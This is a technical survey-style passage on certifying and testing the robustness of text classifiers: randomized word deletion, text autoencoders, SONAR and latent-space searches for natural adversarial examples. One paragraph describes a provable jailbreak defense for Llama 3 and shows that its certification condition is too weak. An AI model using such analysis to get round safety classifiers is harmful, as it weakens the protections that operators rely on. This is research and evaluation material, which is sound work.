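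Even a unanimous vote certifies no more than $\log_p \tfrac{1}{2}$ edits of any kind, which is 3 at a deletion rate of 80%, 6 at 90% and 13 at 95%. A large radius therefore requires deleting nearly every word. At 90%, a copy of a six-word sentence has a 53% chance of being empty, so the majority vote gives every sentence of six words or fewer the label that the original classifier gives to an empty text.

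The program estimates the vote shares from a sample because nobody can count the votes of all possible copies. For CERT-ED, the team used 1,000 copies to choose the label and 4,000 more to bound the shares with 95% confidence. They also fine-tuned the original classifier, RoBERTa, on shortened texts. The table's last column gives the highest radius the formula allows.

| Task | Average words | Ordinary accuracy | Voting accuracy | Median radius | Highest possible |
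|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
| Film review sentiment | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 | 13 |

On spam and unreliable news, the formula limits the result more than the classifier does. Huang and colleagues found the same in RS-Del, where they classified programs as harmless or malicious from their raw bytes. On one dataset, deleting 99.5% of the bytes lowered accuracy only from 98.9% to 96.5%, and the median radius was 137 bytes, when the formula allows at most 138.

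An earlier method, *Text-CRS* (2023), also offers a certificate for word deletion. But according to Huang and colleagues, its guarantee covers no edits of the general kind when the text is longer than two words.

CERT-ED's certified accuracy on news topics falls quickly as the number of edits grows, which a median does not show. Certified accuracy is the share of texts with both a correct label and a certificate for the given number of edits. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports 84.7% for one edit, 60.3% for three and 14.5% for five.

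Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, raise the deletion rate for long texts so that about the same number of words remains whatever the length. This increased the average radius by more than 50% and lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points. They also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In CERT-ED's results for texts of about 230 words, each extra edit adds about six orders of magnitude, so a gain of 30 corresponds to roughly five more edits.

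### Certificates for large language models

Recent certificates for large language models cover replaced words, not deleted ones. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) makes copies of a text with some words swapped for synonyms, discards those whose meaning has drifted, and takes a vote of the model's answers to the rest. It also uses a language model to delete the less informative words, but it does this before the proof starts, so the certificate covers only replacements among the words that remain.

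Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide random tokens of a request from Llama 3's attention and take a vote on whether the request is harmful. In their tests, this cut the success rate of one type of attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. Their proof compares two texts position by position, so deleting the first word can count as changing the entire text, because every later word moves forward one place.

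The condition in their algorithm is also too weak, even for replaced tokens. If $q$ is the probability that a random copy shows none of the replaced tokens, it certifies a result only if $\mu_1 - \mu_2 > 1 - 2q$. The right-hand side should be $2 - 2q$, because replaced tokens can move votes from the winner to the runner-up. Suppose each copy shows 10 of 20 tokens and an attacker replaces one, so $q$ is one half. The algorithm would certify a vote of 51% to 49%, although the replaced token appears in half the copies and could easily reverse the result. The measured fall in successful attacks doesn't depend on this condition.

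The proof for randomized deletion doesn't depend on the model's size, so it could in principle cover a large model. The main obstacle is the amount of computation. At 5,000 copies per text, certifying a test of 1,000 items would take five million runs. The model would also have to handle texts missing 80% or more of their words.

Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the thousands of runs for the certificate with one run and a confidence threshold set in advance on a sample of ordinary inputs. Choosing the label takes another 50 runs. The guarantee then holds only on average, with false approvals for up to 5% of inputs. On news topics, certified accuracy for three edits fell from 60.3% to 23.5%. The version with fewer runs covers only inserted words. Their text model was RoBERTa, from 2019.

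### A certified deletion can remove "not"

None of these proofs shows that the correct label survives the deletions they cover. The review "The film is not good" has five versions with one word missing:

| Remaining text | Correct label |
|---|---|
| "film is not good" | negative |
| "The is not good" | negative |
| "The film not good" | negative |
| "The film is good" | positive |
| "The film is not" | unclear |

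If a classifier labels the full review as negative with a certified radius of one deletion, it must also label "The film is good" as negative. The certificate is correct, but it proves that the classifier mislabels the shorter sentence. The review still counts as a success in certified accuracy, which uses only the label of the original text. If the certificate covers insertions as well as deletions, a classifier that labels both sentences correctly can't have a radius of one on either.

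Random deletion makes this kind of mistake more likely. At a deletion rate of 80%, four fifths of the copies of "The film is not good" lose the word "not", and these are indistinguishable from copies of "The film is good". A voting classifier that gets both sentences right can therefore give "negative" at most 60% of the vote on the first. This probably helps explain why film reviews lost the most accuracy in the CERT-ED experiments. Huang and colleagues suggest the same explanation, and point out that detecting fake news usually depends on features spread across the text.

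The researchers who developed these certificates know about the problem. In RS-Del, Huang and colleagues note that "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" are both one word away from "He likes cat", so a certified radius of one around that sentence means at least one wrong prediction. AdaptDel calls edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for preserving meaning. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) uses the term "invariance adversarial example" for undersensitivity within a fixed bound. In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) argue that the definition of robustness borrowed from work on images is a poor fit for language.

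One remedy is to certify a smaller set of edits. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) lets the user specify the set, for example deleting up to two stop words and replacing up to two words with synonyms. Allowing only stop words to be deleted excludes many harmful deletions, as long as "not" isn't on the list of stop words.

Otherwise, someone still has to read the shortened texts, and for a 20-word review a certificate for ten deletions covers 616,665 of them.

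## How a text autoencoder turns a sentence into a vector and back

A tester who changes a sentence's vector instead of deleting words needs a model besides the target model to turn sentences into vectors and back. A text autoencoder does this with two neural networks. The encoder $E$ maps a sentence $x$ to a vector $z = E(x)$, which has the same number of entries regardless of the sentence's length. The decoder generates a sentence from $z$ one word at a time. The set of all possible vectors is called the latent space.

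At each step, the decoder gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on $z$ and on the words already written. Training adjusts both networks to lower the reconstruction loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = -\log p(x \mid E(x)) = -\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i},\, E(x))$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th word and $x_{<i}$ stands for the words before it. If the decoder gives the four words of "the food is great" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.7, the sentence has a probability of 0.48 and the loss is 0.74. Training needs no labels, because the correct output is the input.

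### What reconstruction leaves open

This loss covers only the vectors of training sentences, but a tester decodes other points nearby and needs the results to be fluent sentences with similar meanings.

An ordinary autoencoder often produces ungrammatical text when it decodes a point between two sentence vectors. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) decoded points on the straight line between the vectors for "i went to the store to buy some groceries" and "horses are my favorite animal". The outputs included "horses are to buy any groceries" and "horses the favorite any animal".

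The training loss of a text autoencoder doesn't require similar sentences to have similar vectors. Suppose "the soup was cold" and "my flight was late" trade vectors, and the decoder learns the new pairing. The decoder still recovers each sentence from its own vector, so the loss is the same, even though the vector for the soup sentence may now be near those for sentences about airports. Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2020) prove in *Educating Text Autoencoders* that if the networks are flexible enough, every way of assigning a fixed set of vectors to the training sentences has the same best possible loss. Real networks may still give some similar sentences nearby vectors.

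### Giving each sentence a region

A variational autoencoder (VAE) gives each sentence a small region of the latent space instead of a single point. The encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$ for each entry $j$ of the vector, and training draws $z$ at random from that distribution, $q(z \mid x)$. The decoder has to recover the sentence from wherever the draw lands. Left alone, the encoder would shrink the spreads towards zero and return to isolated points, so the VAE maximises an objective with a second term:

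$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the sentence's distribution is from a standard Gaussian, $p(z)$. It equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\big)$$

This penalises small spreads and means far from 0, so the regions lie closer together around the origin, with fewer gaps between them. But the penalty is zero only when every mean is 0 and every spread is 1. All sentences then have the same distribution, so the vector contains no information about the sentence.

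Most of Bowman and colleagues' early training runs ended in this state. Their decoder could predict each word fairly well from the words before it. Early in training, the random draws made the vector unreliable, so the decoder learned to ignore it. Storing information in the vector then did nothing to improve the decoder's predictions, so training no longer pushed the encoder to store any.

One remedy was to start training with no KL penalty and gradually raise its weight to 1. The other, word dropout, was to hide some of the previous words from the decoder so that it had to get more information from the vector. Even so, the average KL divergence on newspaper text was only 2, which is enough information to tell apart about seven kinds of sentence ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). Hiding all the previous words raised it to 15, but a similar decoder trained on novels wrote fragments such as "i i hear some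 of of of" when all the previous words were hidden.

Shen and colleagues later found the same difficulty when they trained a standard VAE on restaurant reviews. Its reconstructions had a BLEU score close to 0. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. Word dropout raised the score to 12.8 at best. They got useful reconstructions by multiplying the KL term by 0.15, but this also makes the term less effective at closing the gaps.

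The amount of information in the vector determines how much the decoded sentence changes when a tester moves the vector slightly. *On the Importance of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence Term in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) trained VAEs to hold the KL divergence at 3, 15 or 100 and decoded series of neighbouring points. At 3, the decoder tended to repeat the same sentence. At the higher values, it responded more to small moves. A target model could pass many tests made with the decoder trained at 3 simply because its input would often stay the same.

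A VAE can also change a sentence even when its vector isn't perturbed. One of Bowman and colleagues' VAEs returned "i went to the kitchen" intact, and random draws from the same region gave "i went to my apartment" and "i turned back to the table". But it turned "we looked out at the setting sun" into "they were laughing at the same time". A tester therefore has to decode the unperturbed vector first to avoid mistaking the autoencoder's errors for effects of the perturbation.

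Smoothness doesn't guarantee that a small change to the vector preserves the label either. On one of their paths through the VAE's latent space, every sentence is grammatical, but "i want to be with you" comes directly before "i do n't want to be with you". They also note that sentences with similar syntax and opposite sentiment can have similar vectors.

### Adding a critic

The KL term acts on each sentence separately. The adversarially regularized autoencoder (ARAE), which Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders*, shapes the whole cloud of vectors at once. Its encoder gives each sentence one exact vector. A generator network turns random noise into further vectors, and a critic network gives a score to any vector. The objective is

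$$\min \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda\, W(P_{\text{enc}}, P_{\text{gen}})$$

where $W$, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far the cloud of encoded sentences would have to move to match the cloud from the generator. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this matters. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The encoder and decoder lower the reconstruction loss.
2. The critic learns to score the two clouds as differently as possible, which gives an estimate of $W$.
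3. The encoder and generator learn to reduce that difference.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues first tried a fixed Gaussian in place of the generator, but the model's outputs varied too little. A trained generator turns fresh noise into vectors that resemble those of real sentences, so the decoder can usually turn them into sensible sentences. Zhao, Dua and Singh search for natural adversarial examples using ARAE with an added inverter, which maps a sentence back to the generator's noise.

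However, the critic receives only the vectors, not the sentences they encode. If the soup sentence and the flight sentence swapped vectors, the cloud would stay the same, so ARAE's training objective rewards placing similar sentences together no more than a plain autoencoder's does.

### Deleting words during training

Shen and colleagues' remedy is to delete words. They start from the adversarial autoencoder (AAE), a relative of ARAE that uses a fixed Gaussian and a network that tries to tell encoded sentences from Gaussian samples. Their version, the denoising adversarial autoencoder (DAAE), randomly deletes words from each sentence before encoding it and requires the decoder to write the full original. If $\tilde{x}$ is the shortened sentence, the loss becomes

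$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x \mid E(\tilde{x}))\big]$$

Similar sentences now affect each other because deleting words can reduce them to the same fragment. At a deletion rate of 30%, "the food was great" and "the food was awful" each have about a 10% chance of becoming "the food was". The encoder gives that fragment a single vector, from which the decoder should sometimes write one sentence and sometimes the other. The proof assumes a limit on how fast the decoder's probabilities can change as the vector moves. Placing both full sentences near the fragment, and so near each other, therefore gives a lower reconstruction loss than placing them far apart.

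Shen and colleagues prove this for a small case with two pairs of similar sentences and two pairs of nearby vectors. If the noise often turns a sentence into the other one in its pair, the loss is lowest when similar sentences get nearby vectors. They also trained both models on artificial strings of 50 zeros and ones, which fell into five clusters. The AAE reconstructed every string perfectly but mixed the clusters together in its latent space, while the DAAE kept them apart.

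The test on real text used 444,000 restaurant review sentences of under 16 words. It measured how many of each test sentence's ten nearest neighbours by edit distance (the number of word changes needed to turn one sentence into another) were also close in latent space. The DAAE recovered 1.5 to 2 times as many of these neighbours as the AAE, and ARAE recovered fewer than 1%. For a compliment about a "fantastic, attentive and personable" waitress, the DAAE's five nearest sentences were all compliments about staff, while the AAE's five included a complaint about a bland crab sandwich.

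The measure suits the DAAE because deletion noise groups sentences by shared words, which edit distance also measures. Shen and colleagues found that deleting words gave better recall than masking or replacing them. They suggest this is because, of the three, only deletion changes a sentence's length.

They also compared reconstruction with the fluency of text decoded from random points. The AAE reconstructed sentences almost perfectly but produced poor ones from random points. Heavily penalised VAEs produced fluent sentences from random points but reconstructed poorly. At any given level of reconstruction, the DAAE produced more fluent text than the other designs. This is good evidence that training with deleted words makes the space smoother, at least for short reviews.

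But deletion groups sentences that share words, even when their labels differ. At the same 30% rate, "The film is not good" becomes "The film is good" 7% of the time ($0.3 \times 0.7^4$). The decoder is then trained to write the negative sentence from the positive one's vector, which pulls the two sentences' vectors together. "This movie is pretty poor" shares only the word "is" with the negative review, so deletion does almost nothing to bring their vectors closer.

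### One sentence at three distances

Shen and colleagues moved a sentence's vector in a chosen direction. They subtracted the average vector of negative sentences from that of positive ones to get a "sentiment vector" $v$, then added multiples of $v$ to the vector of "the food is entirely tasteless and slimy".

| Vector decoded | AAE | DAAE |
|---|---|---|
| $z + v$ | (same as the original) | the food is tremendous and fresh |
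| $z + 1.5v$ | (same as the original) | the food is sensational and fresh |
| $z + 2v$ | the food is entirely and beef | the food is gigantic |

The AAE's sentence stays the same until it becomes incoherent. The DAAE's sentence changes with the shortest move and stays grammatical, but that move also reverses its sentiment label. This direction was chosen to change sentiment, so a random move of the same length would probably affect it less. At the longest distance, the DAAE's sentence is still fluent but mostly unrelated to the original.

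Averages over the test sentences show the same pattern. Going from $v$ to $2v$ lowers the DAAE's BLEU score against the original from 40.9 to 7.3 and raises its perplexity from 40 to 62. Perplexity is lower when a language model assigns the text a higher probability. The AAE keeps more of the wording, with BLEU falling from 86.0 to 27.4, but its perplexity rises from 34 to 140.

### SONAR

These autoencoders are small and handle only one kind of text. *SONAR* (Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, 2023) adapts a translation model with about a billion parameters into a general autoencoder for 200 languages. It has 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers. A normal translation model gives the decoder a separate vector for every input token. SONAR averages these into one vector of 1,024 numbers, which is the decoder's only information about the sentence.

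The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MT}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAE}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MT}}$ is the loss for translating the sentence into another language. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}}$ is the squared distance between the vectors of a sentence and its translation, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAE}}$ is the loss for restoring a sentence from a corrupted copy. Translation brings together sentences that mean the same thing without sharing any words, which deletion noise does not do.

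Duquenne and colleagues tested several combinations. Each search error in this table is the share of sentences whose nearest English vector does not belong to the right translation. The wrong candidates include near-copies with a different name, number or causal relation.

| Training | Reconstruction (BLEU) | Search errors |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 28.6 | 19.6% |
| Translation and plain reconstruction | 94.6 | 65.7% |
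| All three parts of the SONAR loss | 32.4 | 15.2% |
| The same, with further decoder training | 41.7 | 15.2% |

The second row shows that one vector can hold nearly every word of a sentence, but copying the words exactly made the vectors much worse at matching meanings. For the last row, they froze the encoder, picked random points between the vectors of a sentence and its translation, and trained the decoder to write the translation from those points. This trains the decoder on points that don't correspond to any sentence, which are also the kind a tester produces by perturbing a sentence vector.

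The scores are averages over 200 languages, many of which have little training data. For English alone, the standard decoder scores between 70 and 80 on several kinds of text. BLEU also counts a good paraphrase as an error. In one example, the reconstruction of a long sentence about a diabetes specialist kept every name but changed "cautioned" to "warned" and "early days" to "early stages".

SONAR has since become the usual choice for decoding sentence vectors. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025), for example, searches SONAR's latent space for damaging paraphrases. A successor, *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), covers 4,200 language varieties and adds training on hard negatives, which are wrong matches that closely resemble the right one. *CDAE* (Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) is also a denoising autoencoder trained on text with deleted words, but its decoder reconstructs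 BERT's vector for the sentence rather than the sentence itself, so it doesn't produce text that a tester could use.

### How far a SONAR vector can move

There is no single safe distance. Researchers at Meta measured this in 2024 while building the Large Concept Model, a language model that predicts a vector for each next sentence instead of predicting one token at a time. They rescaled each SONAR vector $z$, mixed it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and decoded the result:

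$$z_\alpha = \sqrt{1-\alpha}\; z + \sqrt{\alpha}\; \epsilon$$

They tried nine values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 on 50 million pieces of text. The wording changed faster than the meaning, which was measured with a separate encoder. Long sentences degraded sooner than short ones, and links, identifiers and numbers were among the most fragile text. A decoder with extra training on noisy vectors tolerated the changes noticeably better than the standard one, so how far a vector can move depends on the decoder as well as the vector space.

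*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of numbers decoding wrongly after a very small change to the vectors. It adds noise of length 0.03 to the vectors of two sentences from a US government cost estimate and decodes them ten times. The general wording barely changes, but all ten versions get the original range of "$7.7 to $87 million" wrong, with results such as "$77–$87 million" and "$7,700 to $8,700". The total of $29 million is correct in all ten. The paper does not decode the vectors without noise, so SONAR may have garbled the range even without it.

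Other evidence suggests that the decoder contributes to errors in numbers. Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025), in *SONAR-LLM*, trained a model that works with SONAR vectors to find exact numbers in long texts. It succeeded 21.6% of the time with the standard decoder, and 41% when they trained the decoder too. Even a tiny change to a sentence's vector may therefore change the correct answer to a maths problem or a question about a price.

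Larger moves can change a sentence in jumps. On the line from "I like to run in the park" to "I like to walk in the library", the point a quarter of the way along still decodes to the first sentence. The halfway point decodes to "I like to walk in the park", and the three-quarter point decodes to the second sentence. In another of the paper's examples, the line runs from a restaurant review with terrible food and slow service to one with praise for both. The halfway point decodes to a review with excellent food but slow service. Both halfway sentences are fluent, but a tester could not safely assume that the negative label still applies to the mixed review.

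Decoding a point off the line between two sentence vectors is riskier than decoding one on it. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* also takes two long sentences about planning a journey and decodes a random point that is as far from the midpoint of their vectors as the vectors themselves are. The resulting sentence is grammatical, but it describes a "pernicious intercontinental journey" that "was not aware of any substantial obstacle arrangements".

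Results from language models that predict SONAR vectors suggest that the space has such gaps even in places that look central. Dragunov and colleagues trained several of these models on short children's stories and had GPT-4o grade the continuations. A model that minimised the squared distance to the correct next vector scored 2.1 for grammar. The same architecture scored 7.1 when they trained it on the words that the frozen decoder produced, and an ordinary language model scored 9.1. When several sentences could come next, the average of their vectors gives the smallest expected squared error, but that average need not be the vector of any sentence.

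Fluent text whose vector is close to the original's can also mean the opposite. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* edits a long sentence saying that extra funding "may be available" for a grants programme. Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a SONAR vector with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gives 0.98. This is one pair of edits to one sentence, but here any minimum similarity that accepted the harmless edit would also have accepted the negation.

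## Searching near a sentence's vector for a failure

Zhao and colleagues object in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* that word erasure often leaves a sentence ungrammatical or changes its meaning. They also find adversarial noise in images unnatural. A classifier in everyday use is unlikely to receive a picture with carefully computed noise, so testers learn little from a failure on one about how the classifier handles ordinary variation.

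They instead look for failures among sentences that someone might plausibly write. They decode many vectors near the original sentence's vector and keep the nearest one whose decoded sentence changes the target model's answer. They use that vector's distance from the original as a measure of the model's robustness. The paper appeared in 2018. An early draft from 2017 has some different figures and a few extra ones.

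### Finding the vector behind a sentence

The text model is ARAE, the autoencoder that uses a critic to make generated vectors resemble those of real sentences. In this version, the encoder $E$ turns a sentence into a vector of 300 numbers. The generator $G$ turns 100 numbers of Gaussian noise into a vector of the same kind, and the decoder turns either vector into a sentence.

The codes of real sentences probably fill only part of the 300-dimensional space, so a small change made directly to a code could produce one unlike any the decoder was trained on. Perturbing the noise instead makes this less likely, because the generator has learned to turn noise into realistic codes.

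The generator runs only from noise to code, so ARAE alone can't show which noise vector belongs to a given sentence. Zhao and colleagues add an inverter $I$, a small network that runs the other way. Once the rest of ARAE is trained, they train the inverter to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big\| G(I(E(x))) - E(x) \big\| \;+\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(z,\, I(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The left-hand term is a reconstruction error, which is small if a real sentence's code is nearly unchanged after being mapped to noise and back. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is zero when the inverter's outputs have the same distribution as the Gaussian noise. For images, the right-hand term is instead the distance between each noise vector and its own reconstruction, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*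 (2019). The text version is looser because it compares only the distributions.

A sentence $x$ then goes through six steps:

1. The encoder turns it into the code $E(x)$.
2. The inverter turns the code into the noise vector $z = I(E(x))$.
3. The tester adds a small random vector to get $\tilde{z}$.
4. The generator turns $\tilde{z}$ into a new code.
5. The decoder writes a sentence from that code.
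6. The target model $f$ answers for the new sentence.

If $\mathrm{dec}$ stands for the decoder, the adversarial example is

$$x^* = \mathrm{dec}(G(z^*)), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde{z}} \|\tilde{z} - z\| \;\text{ such that }\; f\big(\mathrm{dec}(G(\tilde{z}))\big) \neq f(x)$$

In words, it is the decoded text of the nearest vector that changes the target model's output. This definition doesn't use the correct label of either sentence.

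As with a VAE, the sentence decoded from the unperturbed $z$ may already differ from $x$. If the target model gives that sentence a different answer, the search will probably stop almost at once and count the change as a failure of the model. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the search depends on an accurate inverter. They found that adjusting $z$ further for each input, with the generator fixed, improved the adversarial examples.

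The method also suits only short texts. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) argues that such generative models don't produce meaningful long sentences, and says the longest sentences Zhao and colleagues handled had 30 words. Their appendix describes training on SNLI sentences of up to ten words.

### Searching outwards, or from coarse to fine

Zhao and colleagues treat the target model as a black box, so they have no gradients to follow and sample at random instead. Their simpler algorithm searches in widening shells around $z$:

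1. Start with a radius $r$ of 0.
2. Draw 100 random vectors with lengths between $r$ and $r + 0.01$. Add each one to $z$, decode the result and run the target model.
3. If any answers differ from $f(x)$, return the closest of those examples and stop.
4. Otherwise, add 0.01 to $r$ and go back to step 2.

If the target model's answer first changes at a distance of 0.26, the program has searched 26 shells and run the model 2,600 times for one sentence.

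The other algorithm, hybrid shrinking search, starts with a wide radius and narrows it. Suppose the upper limit is 1 and the closest failure among the samples is at 0.6. The program then samples between 0 and 0.6. If it finds no failure, it raises the lower limit halfway, to 0.3, and samples between 0.3 and 0.6. Whenever it finds a closer failure, that distance becomes the new upper limit and the lower limit returns to 0. It stops when the range is narrower than 0.01.

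The program then searches inwards from the closest failure found so far, one thin shell at a time, and stops after finding no failures in a set number of consecutive shells. Wiyatno and colleagues report that this was four times faster than searching outwards and gave similar results.

Neither algorithm is certain to find the nearest failure. In 100 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and the closest of 100 random samples to any particular direction is typically about 75 degrees away from it. The search can therefore easily miss a narrow region of failures close to $z$ and find a wider one further out. The distance it returns is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest failure, and it depends on how common failures are as well as how near they are.

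### Better models, longer searches

In the main text experiment, Zhao and colleagues searched near the vectors of 1,260 NLI test sentences. They changed each hypothesis and kept its premise fixed. They compared three target models. The simplest averages the word embeddings of each sentence and adds a single layer. The other two are an LSTM and a TreeLSTM, which combines words according to the sentence's grammatical structure.

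They also ran a pilot study on the two stronger models. Four people answered questions about changed hypotheses for 20 sentence pairs.

| Target model | Test accuracy | Average latent distance | Judged grammatical | Judged similar to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word averages | 62.04% | 0.12 | not tested | not tested |
| LSTM | 69.60% | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| TreeLSTM | 89.04% | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

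The early draft gives 0.17 for the TreeLSTM instead of 0.26, but the order is the same. It also reports that the TreeLSTM needed the longest move for 54% of sentences, the LSTM for 35% and the word-average model for 11%.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that more accurate models take larger changes to fool, so a tester could use the distance to compare black-box models without labelled data. They also trained 80 classifiers on pictures of handwritten digits, varying the layer size, regularisation and amount of training data, and again the average distance rose with accuracy.

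These distances are all short. A vector of 100 Gaussian numbers is typically about 10 long, and two random ones are about 14 apart. If the inverter's vectors follow the same distribution, even the TreeLSTM's average of 0.26 is less than 2% of the distance between two unrelated sentences. A tester might expect a move that small to barely change the meaning.

The pilot study suggests otherwise, at least for the TreeLSTM, because only 58% of answers called its changed hypotheses similar to the originals. The paper's general examples of perturbed sentences also vary a great deal. "A man playing an electric guitar on stage" turns into sentences in which he plays an acoustic guitar, plays an accordion or is playing "with an elephant". Zhao and colleagues describe these examples as "semantically close" to the original. The two guitar sentences are close in topic, but if the premise describes an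 electric guitar, changing "electric" to "acoustic" in the hypothesis turns entailment into contradiction. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* makes the related objection that testers can't build their knowledge of a task into the generator, so they can't make sure it learns the right kind of similarity.

### Is "contradiction" still right?

One of the paper's examples pairs a premise about a man in blue jean shorts who is grilling with the original hypothesis "The man is walking his dog". The two contradict each other on the usual assumption that both describe the same scene and that nobody grills while walking a dog. All three models labelled the pair correctly, and the search then found a changed hypothesis for each model.

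| Target model | Changed hypothesis | Model's new answer | Is "contradiction" still right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word averages | The man is walking by the dog. | entailment | probably |
| LSTM | The person is walking a dog. | entailment | yes |
| TreeLSTM | A man is winning a race. | neither | debatable |

In the LSTM's example, "entailment" is clearly wrong, because the changed hypothesis is nearly a paraphrase of the original and nothing in the premise suggests a dog.

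The change from "his dog" to "by the dog" in the word-average model's example matters more. A man at a grill might take a few steps past a dog, so some people would choose "neither". But the model's answer is wrong even if the edit changed the correct label, because the premise doesn't establish that there is a dog.

The TreeLSTM's example is harder to judge. A man who is grilling is presumably not winning a race, which favours "contradiction". But the hypothesis now begins with "A man" instead of "The man", so it could be about someone else, in which case "neither" is correct. Either way, the hypothesis has changed meaning, from walking a dog to winning a race. If the original label is still correct, that is because most things a man might do are incompatible with grilling. An entailment label would be much less likely to stay correct after such a change.

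When the definition leaves out the correct label, the search can record a corrected mistake as an adversarial example. In another example, the premise is "The man walks among the large trees", the hypothesis is "The man is lost in the woods", and the correct label is "neither". The word-average model wrongly answered "contradiction", then correctly answered "neither" after the search changed "in the woods" to the clumsy "at the woods".

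For the LSTM, the search changed "lost" to "crying", and the model's answer went from "neither" to "contradiction". This is a real failure, since a man can cry while walking among trees. For the TreeLSTM, the search produced "The man is lost in a bed", and the answer changed the same way. Most readers would probably agree with the TreeLSTM's new answer, because a man walking among trees is not in bed.

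So the LSTM clearly fails in both of its examples, and the TreeLSTM in neither. Six examples can't show how often this happens, but the early draft reports that people in the pilot study agreed with the LSTM about the changed hypothesis 37% of the time, and with the TreeLSTM 58% of the time.

If "the classifier" here means the model's new answer, as seems likely, people thought that answer was correct for more than half of the TreeLSTM's supposed failures. So at most 42% of them were real failures, compared with at most 63% for the LSTM. If the models were right about the original sentences, the validity rate can't be higher than these figures. It may be lower, because people could also have chosen a label that was neither the original nor the model's new one.

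The draft's image results show the same pattern. Thirteen people judged altered digits for 20 images. They agreed with a weak classifier, a random forest with 90.45% accuracy, on 17% of its altered digits, and with LeNet, a neural network with 98.71% accuracy, on 59%. They chose the random forest's altered digit as closer to the original 87% of the time.

These studies are small: each figure for text rests on about 80 answers, four for each of 20 sentences, and the four answers about one sentence are likely to resemble each other. Dia and colleagues later asked people about 20 hypotheses that this method had produced in attacks on the TreeLSTM. They got similar results, with 79.6% judged sound and 56.3% judged similar to the original, but they had selected the examples by hand.

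The similarity question is also a poor test of meaning. Morris and colleagues warn that people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if the meaning has changed. The LSTM's 81% may therefore be too high.

### What the distance measures

The method assumes that a sentence decoded from a nearby vector has the same correct label as the original, but the search doesn't ensure this. It keeps widening the shells until the model's answer changes. A weak model makes a mistake early, while the sentences are still much like the original. Because a strong model makes fewer mistakes, the search goes further and the sentences become less similar. Eventually it reaches a sentence whose correct label is different, and a good model correctly changes its answer.

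For a sentence that the model originally labels correctly, let $d_{\text{error}}$ be the distance to the nearest sentence that keeps the original label but gets a different answer. Let $d_{\text{label}}$ be the distance to the nearest sentence whose correct label has changed and for which the model's answer changes too. A perfect search would return

$$d = \min(d_{\text{error}},\, d_{\text{label}})$$

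Only $d_{\text{error}}$ measures the robustness the test is supposed to measure. Suppose $d_{\text{label}}$ is 0.3 for two models, and their first mistakes on label-preserving sentences are at 0.5 and 0.9. The search gives both a score of 0.3, although one is much more robust. Even a model that never made a mistake would get 0.3. The stronger the model, the more its score depends on where the autoencoder happens to put sentences with other labels.

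Like other tests that score a stable answer as good, this one gives better scores to undersensitive models. If a model ignores the hypothesis, its answer never changes, so neither distance exists and the search in widening shells never ends. The early draft says the search is guaranteed to find an adversarial example, but this is true only if the model's answer can change. Distance therefore matches accuracy for the models Zhao and colleagues tested, but may not match it for others.

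In the published paper, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method implicitly assumes small perturbations keep an example in its original class, and that large ones may not. They point out that the fast gradient sign method has the same problem, because a large enough $\epsilon$ can also make an image look like something else. They add that even when a perturbation does change the class, its size is still useful for comparing classifiers, because a weaker classifier would have failed after a much smaller change.

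The comparison with images is only partly fair. A tester who uses the fast gradient sign method chooses $\epsilon$ in advance and can check that people still see the same thing at that value. In the latent search, the distance depends on the target model, and it is longest for the models the tester has most reason to trust. The point about comparing classifiers is stronger. If one model fails at a distance of 0.12, on a sentence that has barely changed, and another does not change its answer until 0.26, the second is probably better, even if its answer at 0.26 is correct. But this supports using the distance to rank models of clearly different quality, not to measure how robust a good model is.

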